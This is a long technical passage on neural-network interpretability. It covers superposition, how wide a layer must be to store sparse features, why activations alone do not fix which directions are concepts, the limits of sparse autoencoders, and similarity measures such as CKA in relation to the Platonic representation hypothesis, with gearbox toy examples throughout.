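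When the network had five dimensions for 20 features that were always active, it kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated shapes. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU makes this possible by setting negative cross-talk to zero, so that cross-talk causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

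A network representing five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, arranged their directions in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature causes some positive cross-talk, which a ReLU lets through. The network removed it by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU, and lengthened the directions to make up for the lost signal. The change from dropping a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt, somewhat like a phase change in physics. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, but were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

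### When the information is gone

Superposition can distort a readout, as in the case of three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. The inner product of any two directions is −½. If one feature is active with value t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the exact answer. If two features are active with value 1, each reads as ½, which is too low but still distinguishable.

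If all three are active with the same value, the directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two inputs apart, however much computing power it has. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activation unchanged, so values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same activation as 1, 0 and 0.

A better decoder cannot fix this failure, because the layer does not distinguish the case where all three features are active from the case where none are, and so does not represent the full pattern. A better decoder could help with the linear probe's failure on two opposite features, because the activation still distinguished almost all the cases. If the three features are independent and each is active 1% of the time, all three are active together once in a million inputs, so confusing the two cases may barely hurt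 the network's performance.

### How wide must a layer be?

Suppose a layer must store n features, of which at most k are active on any input. The number of dimensions it needs depends heavily on the decoder. Garg and colleagues studied a single linear map that must read every feature to within a fixed error ε, whichever k features are active and whatever values they take between −1 and 1. With this decoder, the width the layer needs grows almost as fast as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of n.

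To show that this width is enough, they pick the feature directions at random. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If the inner product of every pair is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can't add up to more than ε of cross-talk. To show that a much narrower layer would fail, they prove that any large enough group of features must contain a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. It follows that at least 2k features interfere this much with some other feature, and k of them must push its reading in the same direction. An input that activates exactly those k features breaks the guarantee.

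Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions. The standard version, basis pursuit, finds the combination of feature values that produces the observed activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. It runs a new search for each input instead of applying one fixed map, and the width it needs grows roughly in proportion to k.

| Decoder | Width needed, ignoring constant factors | Conditions |
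|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n is enough; (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary | Every reading within a fixed error for every combination of up to k features; the lower limit assumes that k is at most of the order of log n |
| One linear map, then a cut-off or ReLU | (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary | Features that are either on or off; every combination of up to k must come out right |
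| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact recovery; the directions must be suitable, as random ones usually are |

Suppose there are a million features, of which at most ten are active at once, and errors of up to one half are allowed, which is just enough to tell 0 from 1. The random construction is certain to work at about 22,100 dimensions. If 20 features can be active at once, this rises fourfold, to about 88,400. For sparse optimisation, k log(n/k) rises from 115 to 216, a factor of only 1.9. These last two figures are not widths, because the theorem leaves the constant in front of them open. Increasing the total number of features adds far fewer dimensions than increasing the number active at once. With a billion features instead of a million, and ten active, the linear construction needs only 50% more dimensions.

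The linear readout in this example would have a very low R². Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared error of any linear readout when features are uncorrelated and equally variable, which implies that the average R² can't exceed the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This maximum is the one half found above for the two opposite features, and about 2% for a million features in 22,100 dimensions. Yet with a cut-off at one half, the same kind of readout gets every feature right on every permitted input. R² is low because each feature is so rare that its variance is tiny, and even modest cross-talk produces a mean squared error much larger than that variance.

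The table's second row is consistent with the ReLU's success in the earlier example. Garg and colleagues require correct answers for every combination of up to k features, including very unlikely ones, while the ReLU decoder's 99% was an average over inputs in which the two features almost never occurred together. A cut-off can also save some dimensions in a particular case without changing how fast the required number of dimensions grows.

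If any decoder is allowed, a layer's width alone doesn't limit how many features it can hold. For example, three on-or-off features can share one dimension as h = f₁ + 2f₂ + 4f₃. If h = 5, its binary digits, 101, show that the first and third features are active. The limit here is precision, because storing 50 features this way would need more than 10¹⁵ distinguishable levels.

Shi and colleagues describe an argument that a network may be unable to use a concept if recovering it requires a search such as basis pursuit. The next layer applies only a linear map and a simple non-linear function, so it can't run that search in a single step. Shi and colleagues note that the argument's proponents left the empirical test open. The argument gives some reason to expect that simple decoders can recover whatever the next layer uses, but it is weaker for concepts that several later layers decode together.

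### Words that occur together

Most of these results treat features as independent, but real features often occur together. Prieto and colleagues studied the effect of this by training a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Cross-talk often helped in this network. For example, the direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so when both words are present, each strengthens the reading of the other.

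"Beatles" is an extreme case. The network hardly recovered the word when it was the only one in the input, but R² was above 0.5 in real passages. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing it. A readout for "Beatles" therefore partly depends on the words that usually appear with it, and could fail on a passage that mentions the band in an unusual context.

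The researchers also counted how many words each kind of decoder could recover from a version with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. At that threshold, linear decoders alone would have missed most of the words this network held.

### Concepts spread over neurons, dimensions and layers

Superposition is only one reason a simple readout can miss a concept. A feature can also be spread over many neurons, the individual entries of an activation, without overlapping any other feature, as velocity is in network B. This can happen even when a network has space to spare. Shi and colleagues describe such networks, in which random starting weights happened to place several features on the same neuron and training left them there.

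Researchers studying the Pythia family of language models limited probes to a few neurons. Some individual neurons detected French text. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss, the model's prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The summed activations of three neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly, although neurons of this kind also responded to unrelated phrases.

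Other concepts need several dimensions. Weekdays and months, for example, are arranged in circles, as mentioned earlier. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found these circles in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Saturday.

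Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51° apart. A readout along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tilting the direction slightly separates the pairs, but no single direction puts all seven days in calendar order. A linear readout with a cut-off can still separate any one day from the other six, so seven such readouts would identify every day without revealing that the days form a cycle.

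Researchers disagree about what such shapes mean. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from a company that studies the insides of AI models, treats curves as central to how networks represent the world. Its main example is a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills, but when they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. The network's output therefore depends on position along the curve, which a single straight direction describes poorly.

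The circle of months may simply reflect which months are mentioned near each other. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the raw word counts, because January appears near December and February more often than near August. A network that compresses twelve correlated yes-or-no features will reproduce the circle without representing "time of year" as a continuous quantity. They contrast this with a network trained to say which of two American cities lies further north or west. Its training pairs contained no such correlations, and it learned the cities' coordinates as continuous quantities. Keeping only those coordinates in the cities' representations lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

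Engels and colleagues reported that the models' weekday circles respect a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations around the circle in small steps and found that the model's behaviour changed in jumps, with seven stable regions centred on the days. They looked for anything that might occupy the gaps, including the time of day and uncertainty about which day it is, and found nothing. A value read from halfway between Monday and Tuesday may therefore have no meaning in the model, even though the circle includes that point. This result about weekdays does not necessarily extend to quantities such as the car's position, which do have intermediate values.

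A concept can also be spread across layers. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read. A feature written by one layer stays in the total until another layer cancels it, so the same feature can show up in many layers. Several layers may also build a feature jointly, and an investigator who looks at only one of them then gets a partial or distorted value. Researchers who fitted a single set of features to several layers at once found some that were substantial in most layers, with directions that drifted from one layer to the next. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with joint construction, but that the feature might equally have formed early and then been amplified. The width results above apply to one activation at a time, and Shi and colleagues found no published equivalent for features spread across layers.

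A simple readout can also miss a concept in networks that read their input step by step and carry a memory forward. In small networks of this kind trained to repeat an input after a delay, the direction of a stored feature changes with each step, so a readout that works just after the network reads an input will miss the same input two steps later.

### What is still disputed about large models

Nobody has shown directly that a large language model stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Showing this would require a list of the model's true features, and such lists exist only for artificial data. Superposition was proposed to explain why neurons in language models commonly respond to several unrelated things, but feature directions that are rotated relative to the neurons, or accidents of training, can also produce such neurons. Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured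 how much each cause contributes.

Indirect evidence suggests that language models use strong superposition. Under a model of strong superposition, a network's loss should fall in proportion to one over its width, and a fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, that analysis treated each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final part of the model, where it chooses the next word. It therefore provides little evidence about the more abstract concepts in the middle layers, which matter more for extraction.

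Researchers also disagree about whether trained networks compute with features in superposition or only store them. One team trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and took its low loss as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. A later study found that the training target had accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage vanished without the mixing. A third study removed this flaw and penalised large errors more heavily. The network then did share its neurons, using five to seven for each feature, with each neuron serving ten to twelve features. Such sharing is therefore possible, but it depends on the details of training, and results from toy networks are an unreliable guide to how large models behave.

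Even a complete list of feature directions might not be enough to explain what a network does with its features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they ask readers to treat with low confidence, that superposition also contaminates the connections between features. The calculated effect of one feature on another in a later layer includes contributions that exist only because the feature directions overlap. When they trained the same toy network twice from different starting points, the useful connections were strong both times, but the accidental ones were unrelated between the two runs. They had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model. For at least one feature of that model, useful and accidental connections were of similar size, so discarding the weak ones would not separate them.

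## Why do activations not reveal which directions are the concepts?

Every readout in the previous section required the investigator to already know each feature's direction. With a trained network, she starts with only the activations and weights, and many sets of directions fit them equally well.

### One network, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer produces its activation as a = Uh, where h is the list of numbers before it and U is a matrix of weights, and the next layer begins by computing Wa. Choose any invertible matrix R, meaning a linear transformation that a second matrix, R⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace U with RU, so that the activation becomes a′ = Ra, and replace W with W′ = WR⁻¹. The next layer now computes

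W′a′ = (WR⁻¹)(Ra) = Wa,

which is what it computed before. All later layers receive the same numbers, so the network gives the same output for every input, even though every entry of the altered activation may have changed.

In the gearbox example, network A keeps velocity ω and temperature T in separate entries, so its activation for a gear with ω = 3 and T = 5 is (3, 5). A clockwise rotation by 45 degrees turns (x, y) into ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2), so (3, 5) becomes (5.66, 1.41). The entries are now T + ω and T − ω, each divided by √2. Multiplying both by √2 and flipping the sign of the second gives (8, −2), which is network B's activation.

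Suppose A's next layer forecasts how far the gear will turn in two seconds. It applies the weights (2, 0) and gets 2 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 6. In the rotated network the weights become (√2, −√2), and the forecast is still √2 × 8/√2 − √2 × 2/√2 = 8 − 2 = 6.

Rotation by any other angle would work as well. A layer with a thousand entries has 499,500 independent angles of rotation, and an invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the activations. Rotation preserves the distance between any two activations, so an investigator who studies which inputs lie close together will find the same result in both networks.

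The weights can help locate the concepts. In the rotated network, the row of weights (√2, −√2) points along the new velocity direction, so someone who looked at that row would find velocity. This works only because one forecast depends on velocity alone. If the next layer computed 2ω + T and ω + 3T instead, neither row would point along velocity or temperature.

### When the neurons are special

A nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose the layer applies a ReLU and measures temperature relative to a normal level, so T can be negative. Network A turns (3, −5) into (3, 0). If we rotate before the ReLU, (3, −5) becomes (−1.41, −5.66), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and the next layer's weights can't recover the 3. In general, the only linear changes before a ReLU that the next layer's weights can undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying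 each one by a positive number.

The neuron axes are therefore special in such a layer. Training tends to line features up with them, because a ReLU can then switch off one feature without disturbing the others. However, superposition or chance differences in the starting weights can still put several features on one neuron.

Researchers often look for features in the running total that most language models pass from layer to layer. Layers read from and write to this total through matrices, and no function acts on its entries one by one. Many models divide the total by its length before a layer reads it, but rotating the total doesn't change its length. Researchers therefore have little reason to expect its individual axes to be meaningful.

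### Using statistics to find the axes

The pattern of activations over many inputs can sometimes settle the matter. Whether it does depends on how the features vary.

Suppose ω and T are independent and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and the same variance σ². The probability density of a pair is proportional to

exp(−(ω² + T²)/2σ²).

The density depends only on ω² + T², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of activations is round and rotation does not change it. The rotated entries are also independent Gaussians with variance σ², so even unlimited activations would not show which axes were the original ones. If velocity varied more than temperature, the cloud would be longer in one direction, but an investigator could use this only if she assumed that the two feature directions were at right angles. Without that assumption, an invertible matrix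 can make the cloud round again.

Now suppose each feature is zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. On 81% of inputs both are zero, on 18% exactly one is active, and on 1% both are. A plot of the activations shows a cross, with most of the non-zero points on its arms. If we rotate the network, the cross rotates too, and the arms still show where the features are.

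An investigator can find the arms without a plot by measuring kurtosis, which for a quantity with mean zero is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its variance. Gaussians have a kurtosis of 3. Each feature in this example has a kurtosis of 10. A readout at an angle θ from the first feature has a kurtosis of

3 + 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which falls to 6.5 at 45 degrees and returns to 10 at 90 degrees. She can try every angle and keep the peaks. For Gaussian features the value is 3 at every angle, so there is no peak to find.

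This is the idea behind independent component analysis. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if an invertible linear map mixes independent features, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the mixture determines the features up to order, sign and scale.

The method can return the wrong variables when the concepts are not independent. Friction makes fast gears hot, so in a real gearbox the temperature T might depend on the speed ω as T = cω + e, where c is a constant and e is heat from other sources, such as a warm engine room. If ω and e are independent and not Gaussian, the method returns ω and e. That answer is unique and reproducible, but it includes e instead of the temperature.

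The assumption that the mixing is linear matters just as much. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that without assumptions about both the model and the data, no unsupervised method can reliably find a representation with one feature per entry. Suppose a gear's velocity ω and temperature T are independent and uniform between 0 and 10. We can convert each to a percentile, and each percentile to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. A gear with ω = 3 and T = 5 becomes (3.55, 6.45). Because the rotation leaves the pair independent and Gaussian, the new numbers are also independent and uniform between 0 and 10 over many gears, but each depends on both velocity and temperature. Someone who sees only the data can't tell whether the original pair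 or the new pair produced them.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasises that infinite data would not help. It also notes that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Sparsity may be one such structure. In Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the theorem requires the features to have a probability density, and a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs doesn't have one.

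### What identical outputs guarantee

Two networks with the same outputs could in principle have very different insides. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that for one layer of many common networks the difference can only be a linear map. Their theorem applies to networks that choose among outputs y with probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

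where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the activation of the last hidden layer, with M entries, and g(y) is a list of M weights belonging to output y. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The proof compares two outputs at a time. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).

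If a second network, with activations f′ and weights g′, gives the same probabilities for every input, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Choose M pairs of outputs and put the differences in g into the columns of a matrix L, and those in g′ into L′. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If both matrices are invertible,

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x),

and the same matrix converts one network's activations into the other's for every input.

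The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs, so three could be enough for the gearbox's two-entry layer. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs, which are words and word fragments, many more than the number of entries in its activations.

Agreement up to a linear map is real convergence, and it is stronger than what the natural latents theorem provides. An investigator can estimate the map from examples and apply it with little computation, so neither network's last hidden layer can be a scrambling of the other's that is hard to reverse. But the linear-map theorem allows every invertible matrix, including the one that turns (ω, T) into (ω + T, ω − T). Even if networks A and B gave identical outputs and satisfied every condition, the theorem would not identify velocity in either of them.

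The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, so it doesn't rule out Wentworth's imagined network with an encrypted middle, which could have an ordinary last layer. Roeder and his co-authors compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were much more linearly similar than the three earlier layers they checked. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because models of different sizes don't give identical outputs.

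### When the outputs are only nearly the same

Separately trained networks never match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two networks of the same form can have last-layer activations that are far from linearly related, even when their outputs are arbitrarily close by the usual measure.

The usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal and gives very little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph a 99.9% chance of showing a cat. One gives "dog" 0.09% and "spaceship" 0.01%, and the other swaps those two figures. The divergence is only 0.0018. But Roeder's proof depends on differences between log probabilities, and the difference between "dog" and "spaceship" is 2.2 in one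 classifier and −2.2 in the other.

Nielsen and her co-authors built their example by arranging the activations in clusters, one for each output, and ordering the clusters differently in the second network. They then lengthened the output weights, which made both networks more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The canonical correlation, a score that is 1 when a linear map turns one set of activations into the other, never rose above 0.001.

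The two networks in this example still converge in the broad sense, because moving each cluster to its position in the other network translates between them. But no linear map can do this, so an investigator who had found a direction for some property in one network could not use a matrix to find the corresponding direction in the other.

Two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed the same effect to a lesser degree. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment therefore shows that networks that perform equally well can differ internally, but it doesn't show this for networks with nearly identical outputs.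 The activations were also restricted to two dimensions, where ten clusters must lie around the centre and each has only two neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance that does give a guarantee. It is based on how log probabilities vary, so unlikely outputs count. If two networks are within ε by this distance, a measure of their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in the layer. A value of 1 is high for that measure, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a layer with two entries and 0.0005 for a layer with a thousand. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative.

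In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by the new distance and had more similar internal representations, so training may avoid the worst cases that the theorem does not rule out. Nielsen and her co-authors describe even the exact version of the question as open for earlier layers.

### Can sparsity find the directions?

The most common tool for finding directions without labels is a sparse autoencoder, a small model that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder E and a function σ, such as a ReLU, turn the activation a into a list of feature values z = σ(Ea), and a decoder D rebuilds a as Dz. Training reduces the average squared error between a and Dz, often with a penalty or a fixed limit to keep most entries of z at zero.

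Low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features. Suppose the true feature directions are (1, 0) for velocity and (0, 1) for temperature, and only one is active at a time. An autoencoder with four dictionary entries could use (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and their opposites. For the activation (3, 0), it gives the first two entries the value 2.12 and the others zero, and 2.12 × (1, 1)/√2 + 2.12 × (1, −1)/√2 = (3, 0). This autoencoder can rebuild every activation perfectly even though none of its directions is a feature.

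The rotated dictionary needs two entries to represent what the true one represents with one. If the autoencoder may use only one entry at a time, only the true dictionary works. If it may use two, the two dictionaries again work equally well. The limit can therefore determine which features the autoencoder finds, and nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real network.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of sparse dictionary learning methods. It shows that when the dictionary has more entries than there are true features, the conditions for zero error do not determine a unique solution, and some solutions with zero error recover none of the features.

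Training can also get stuck. In a minimal example, two features share one dictionary entry, which rebuilds both as (½, ½), while a second entry is never active. The total error is 1 when it could be 0, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it.

These results show that bad solutions exist, but not that training usually ends in one. The researchers also trained autoencoders on 1,000 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with each feature zero at least 99% of the time. Autoencoders that kept only the largest few values recovered about 85% of the features with a similarity of at least 0.95, while one with an ordinary ReLU recovered none. The test was fairly easy, with only 1.3 features per dimension.

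Tang and her colleagues address this by fixing some of the dictionary entries to directions that are already known. This raised the recovery of the remaining features from 84.8% to 89.4% for one kind of autoencoder and by about three percentage points for two others. In a real network, someone has to supply the known directions, for example by averaging the activations of labelled images, so the method relies partly on labels to determine which directions are the concepts.

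Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features, and that this solution is unique, in the limit where almost no input activates more than one feature. The proof also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product and that the dictionary has the right size. Outside that limit, even an autoencoder with the right directions can give the wrong values. In one example, three features have true values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two lie in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. The autoencoder gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which puts the second feature below the first even though its true value is twice as large.

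The limit requires very sparse features. If a layer has 1,000 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, only about one input in 2,000 has fewer than two active features. For 99% of inputs to have fewer than two, each feature would have to be active on only about one input in 6,700.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove the most encouraging theorem, that their algorithm recovers every feature under specific conditions on the data. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions with non-negative weights, and they allow more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts a threshold for each dictionary entry so that the entry is active sometimes but not too often. The theorem applies to the solution that training actually finds, not just to the best possible one. A practical version of the algorithm also gave more consistent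 features than standard methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The three sets of results don't conflict, because they concern different algorithms and different assumptions about the data. But nobody can check those assumptions directly in a trained network without knowing its features. Shi and colleagues warn that a recognisable label on a dictionary entry is not evidence that the assumptions hold. Entries called "velocity" and "heat not caused by motion" would both look sensible even if the gearbox used temperature.

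### Would a discrete set of abstractions supply the basis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims, in part, that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, which contains ω and T but not their blends. If so, facts about the world would determine the basis that the activations leave open. A linear map may still allow any angle in the gear's plane, but only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees would put natural abstractions on both axes.

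No theorem yet establishes this. Jenner and colleagues don't expect the set of abstractions to be perfectly discrete, since slightly different abstractions will suit learners with different values and environments. The claim is that these differences are small enough that neighbouring abstractions remain distinct. They mention Charlie Steiner's speculation that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful.

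Even if the claim is true, an investigator needs some way to recognise a natural direction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose using sparsity. They assume that every activation is a non-negative combination of at most K directions from a dictionary of M. They also assume that the directions are spread out well enough for the coefficients to be recoverable, and that every set of K directions occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients. They prove that any equally well-spread dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must use at least K entries on some inputs. If it has M directions and never uses more than K at once, it must be the same dictionary. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K entries on some inputs.

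Under these assumptions, the activations determine the features, which form a discrete set. Peng and his co-authors stress that the theorem doesn't prove that such features exist, and that its conclusion is strong enough to be a reason to doubt the assumptions. They therefore derived falsifiable predictions.

If the features are real, dictionaries of different sizes or trained on different texts should share the most common ones. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% matched, and typically 1%.

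Changing the texts makes this a better test than repeating the same training. Independent component analysis would return the same "heat not caused by motion" every time from the same gearbox data, so agreement between runs would not show that the direction was natural. With data from gearboxes with different amounts of friction, c would change, and so would the recovered directions.

They might not move far enough to be noticed, though. The researchers counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. The angle between velocity and an equal blend of velocity and temperature is 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never come that close, so the matches are not accidents, but they don't distinguish a concept from its blends. A stricter count excluded every direction with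 more than one possible partner and still matched 25% to 57% of directions. A 45-degree rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the matches, because velocity would match both its sum with temperature and the difference between them, and so be excluded, but a 30-degree rotation would still pass the stricter count.

Some features may not have a definite direction. Suppose "pet" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and "pet" is active whenever "dog" is. An activation of (1, 1) is one unit of each. We would get the same activation if we put "dog" along (−½, 1) and added half its value to the value for "pet", since 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−½, 1) = (1, 1). Each feature would still be active on exactly the same inputs. Peng et al. show that this works for any parent and child concept, so the activations can determine when "dog" is active without determining its direction.

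They also proposed a version of the discreteness claim that covers several networks. Different models might share one set of features, which they call "platonic atoms", and differ only in the directions that represent them. To test this, they compared dictionaries of 131,072 entries from the two embedding models, matching entries by the texts that activated them. They found about 11,000 matches at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5, or 8% and 21% of the entries. One of the shared features was "mechanical bearings".

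The shared features include some very specific ones, as the hypothesis predicts. The unmatched majority could be features that only one model has, or real shared features that one of the dictionaries missed or blended. The threshold is again too loose to tell, since an equal blend of velocity and an independent temperature with the same variance has a correlation of 0.71 with velocity. A sharper test would train networks on worlds with known variables, vary how strongly those variables are correlated, and measure whether the recovered directions stay within a few degrees of the variables' directions.

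## Does measured similarity between networks show that their shared concepts can be located?

Many researchers test for convergence by comparing whole layers rather than individual features. They show two networks the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and calculate a single score for how similar the two sets of activations are. A high score is evidence that the networks converge. Whether it also helps locate a concept depends on which differences between the networks the score ignores.

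### Four ways to compare two layers

Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each entry of the first network's activation, shifted so that every column has mean zero. Let Y be the corresponding table for the second network.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. The inner products between all pairs of rows form an n-by-n table called a kernel, which is XXᵀ for the first network and YYᵀ for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two kernels, which works out as

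CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the kernels are proportional and 0 when no entry of one activation correlates with any entry of the other. Rotating the first network's activations replaces X with XR, where RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The kernel becomes XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the score stays the same.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only part of this information. For each input, the researcher finds the k nearest other inputs in each network, calculates the fraction that the networks share, and averages this over all inputs. Rotating a network's representations does not change the score, and neither does changing the distances if each input keeps the same k nearest neighbours.

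A third method fits a matrix that predicts Y from X, then calculates R² on new inputs. The score is perfect whenever an invertible matrix relates the two layers. A stricter version, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections.

The fourth method, neuron matching, pairs individual entries of the two activations and averages the correlations within pairs. It is the only one of the four that rotation affects.

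In the gearbox example, network A stores velocity and temperature as (ω, T) and network B stores (ω + T, ω − T). We can add a network C that stores (10ω, T) and a network D that stores (ω, 10T). If ω and T are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the scores are as follows.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.02 |
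| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The same, and any change that keeps the same nearest neighbours | 1 | About 0.13 with many inputs |
| Fitted linear map (R²) | Any invertible matrix | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron matching | Reordering entries, and multiplying each by a positive number | 0.71 | 1 |

The first three measures give A and B a perfect score, although velocity has its own entry in A but not in B. They would give the same score if B were any other rotation of A, so the score can't be used to find the direction for velocity in B. C and D both give velocity its own entry, but their CKA is almost zero because C's kernel depends almost entirely on velocity and D's on temperature. Neuron matching detects whether two networks have the same axes, but it would also give two copies of B a score of 1, even though B's axes are blends.

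A map fitted to predict A's activations from B's is more useful than a similarity score. If an investigator knows that A's first entry is velocity, she can use the map to read velocity from B, provided the map predicts that entry accurately. A map that explains 95% of the variance in A's activations may still miss velocity altogether if velocity accounts for only 3% of that variance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

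*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

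Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using nearest-neighbour overlap and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more alike. Using images and captions from Wikipedia, they also checked whether an image's neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

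They also reviewed experiments in "stitching", where researchers feed the activations of one network's early layers through a fitted map into the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that a network trained to recognise objects could be joined in this way to one trained to recognise places and still perform well. This is stronger evidence of similarity than a similarity score, because it tests whether the second network can use the first one's activations. But the fitted map can compensate for any rotation between the two networks' activations, so a successful stitch doesn't identify individual features.

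The theoretical argument for the hypothesis leaves the same gap. It assumes an idealised world of discrete events, which each kind of sensor records without losing information. A contrastive learner, trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs, would ideally give observations a and b the representations f(a) and f(b) with

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

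The right-hand side depends only on which events occur together, so a learner trained on images and one trained on text should reach the same kernel. But rotating every representation leaves the left-hand side unchanged. So even in this ideal case, the world determines the angles between representations but not the directions in which a network stores them.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reaches a similar result for models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the solutions for the two kinds are the same up to a rotation.

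### How much of the similarity is real?

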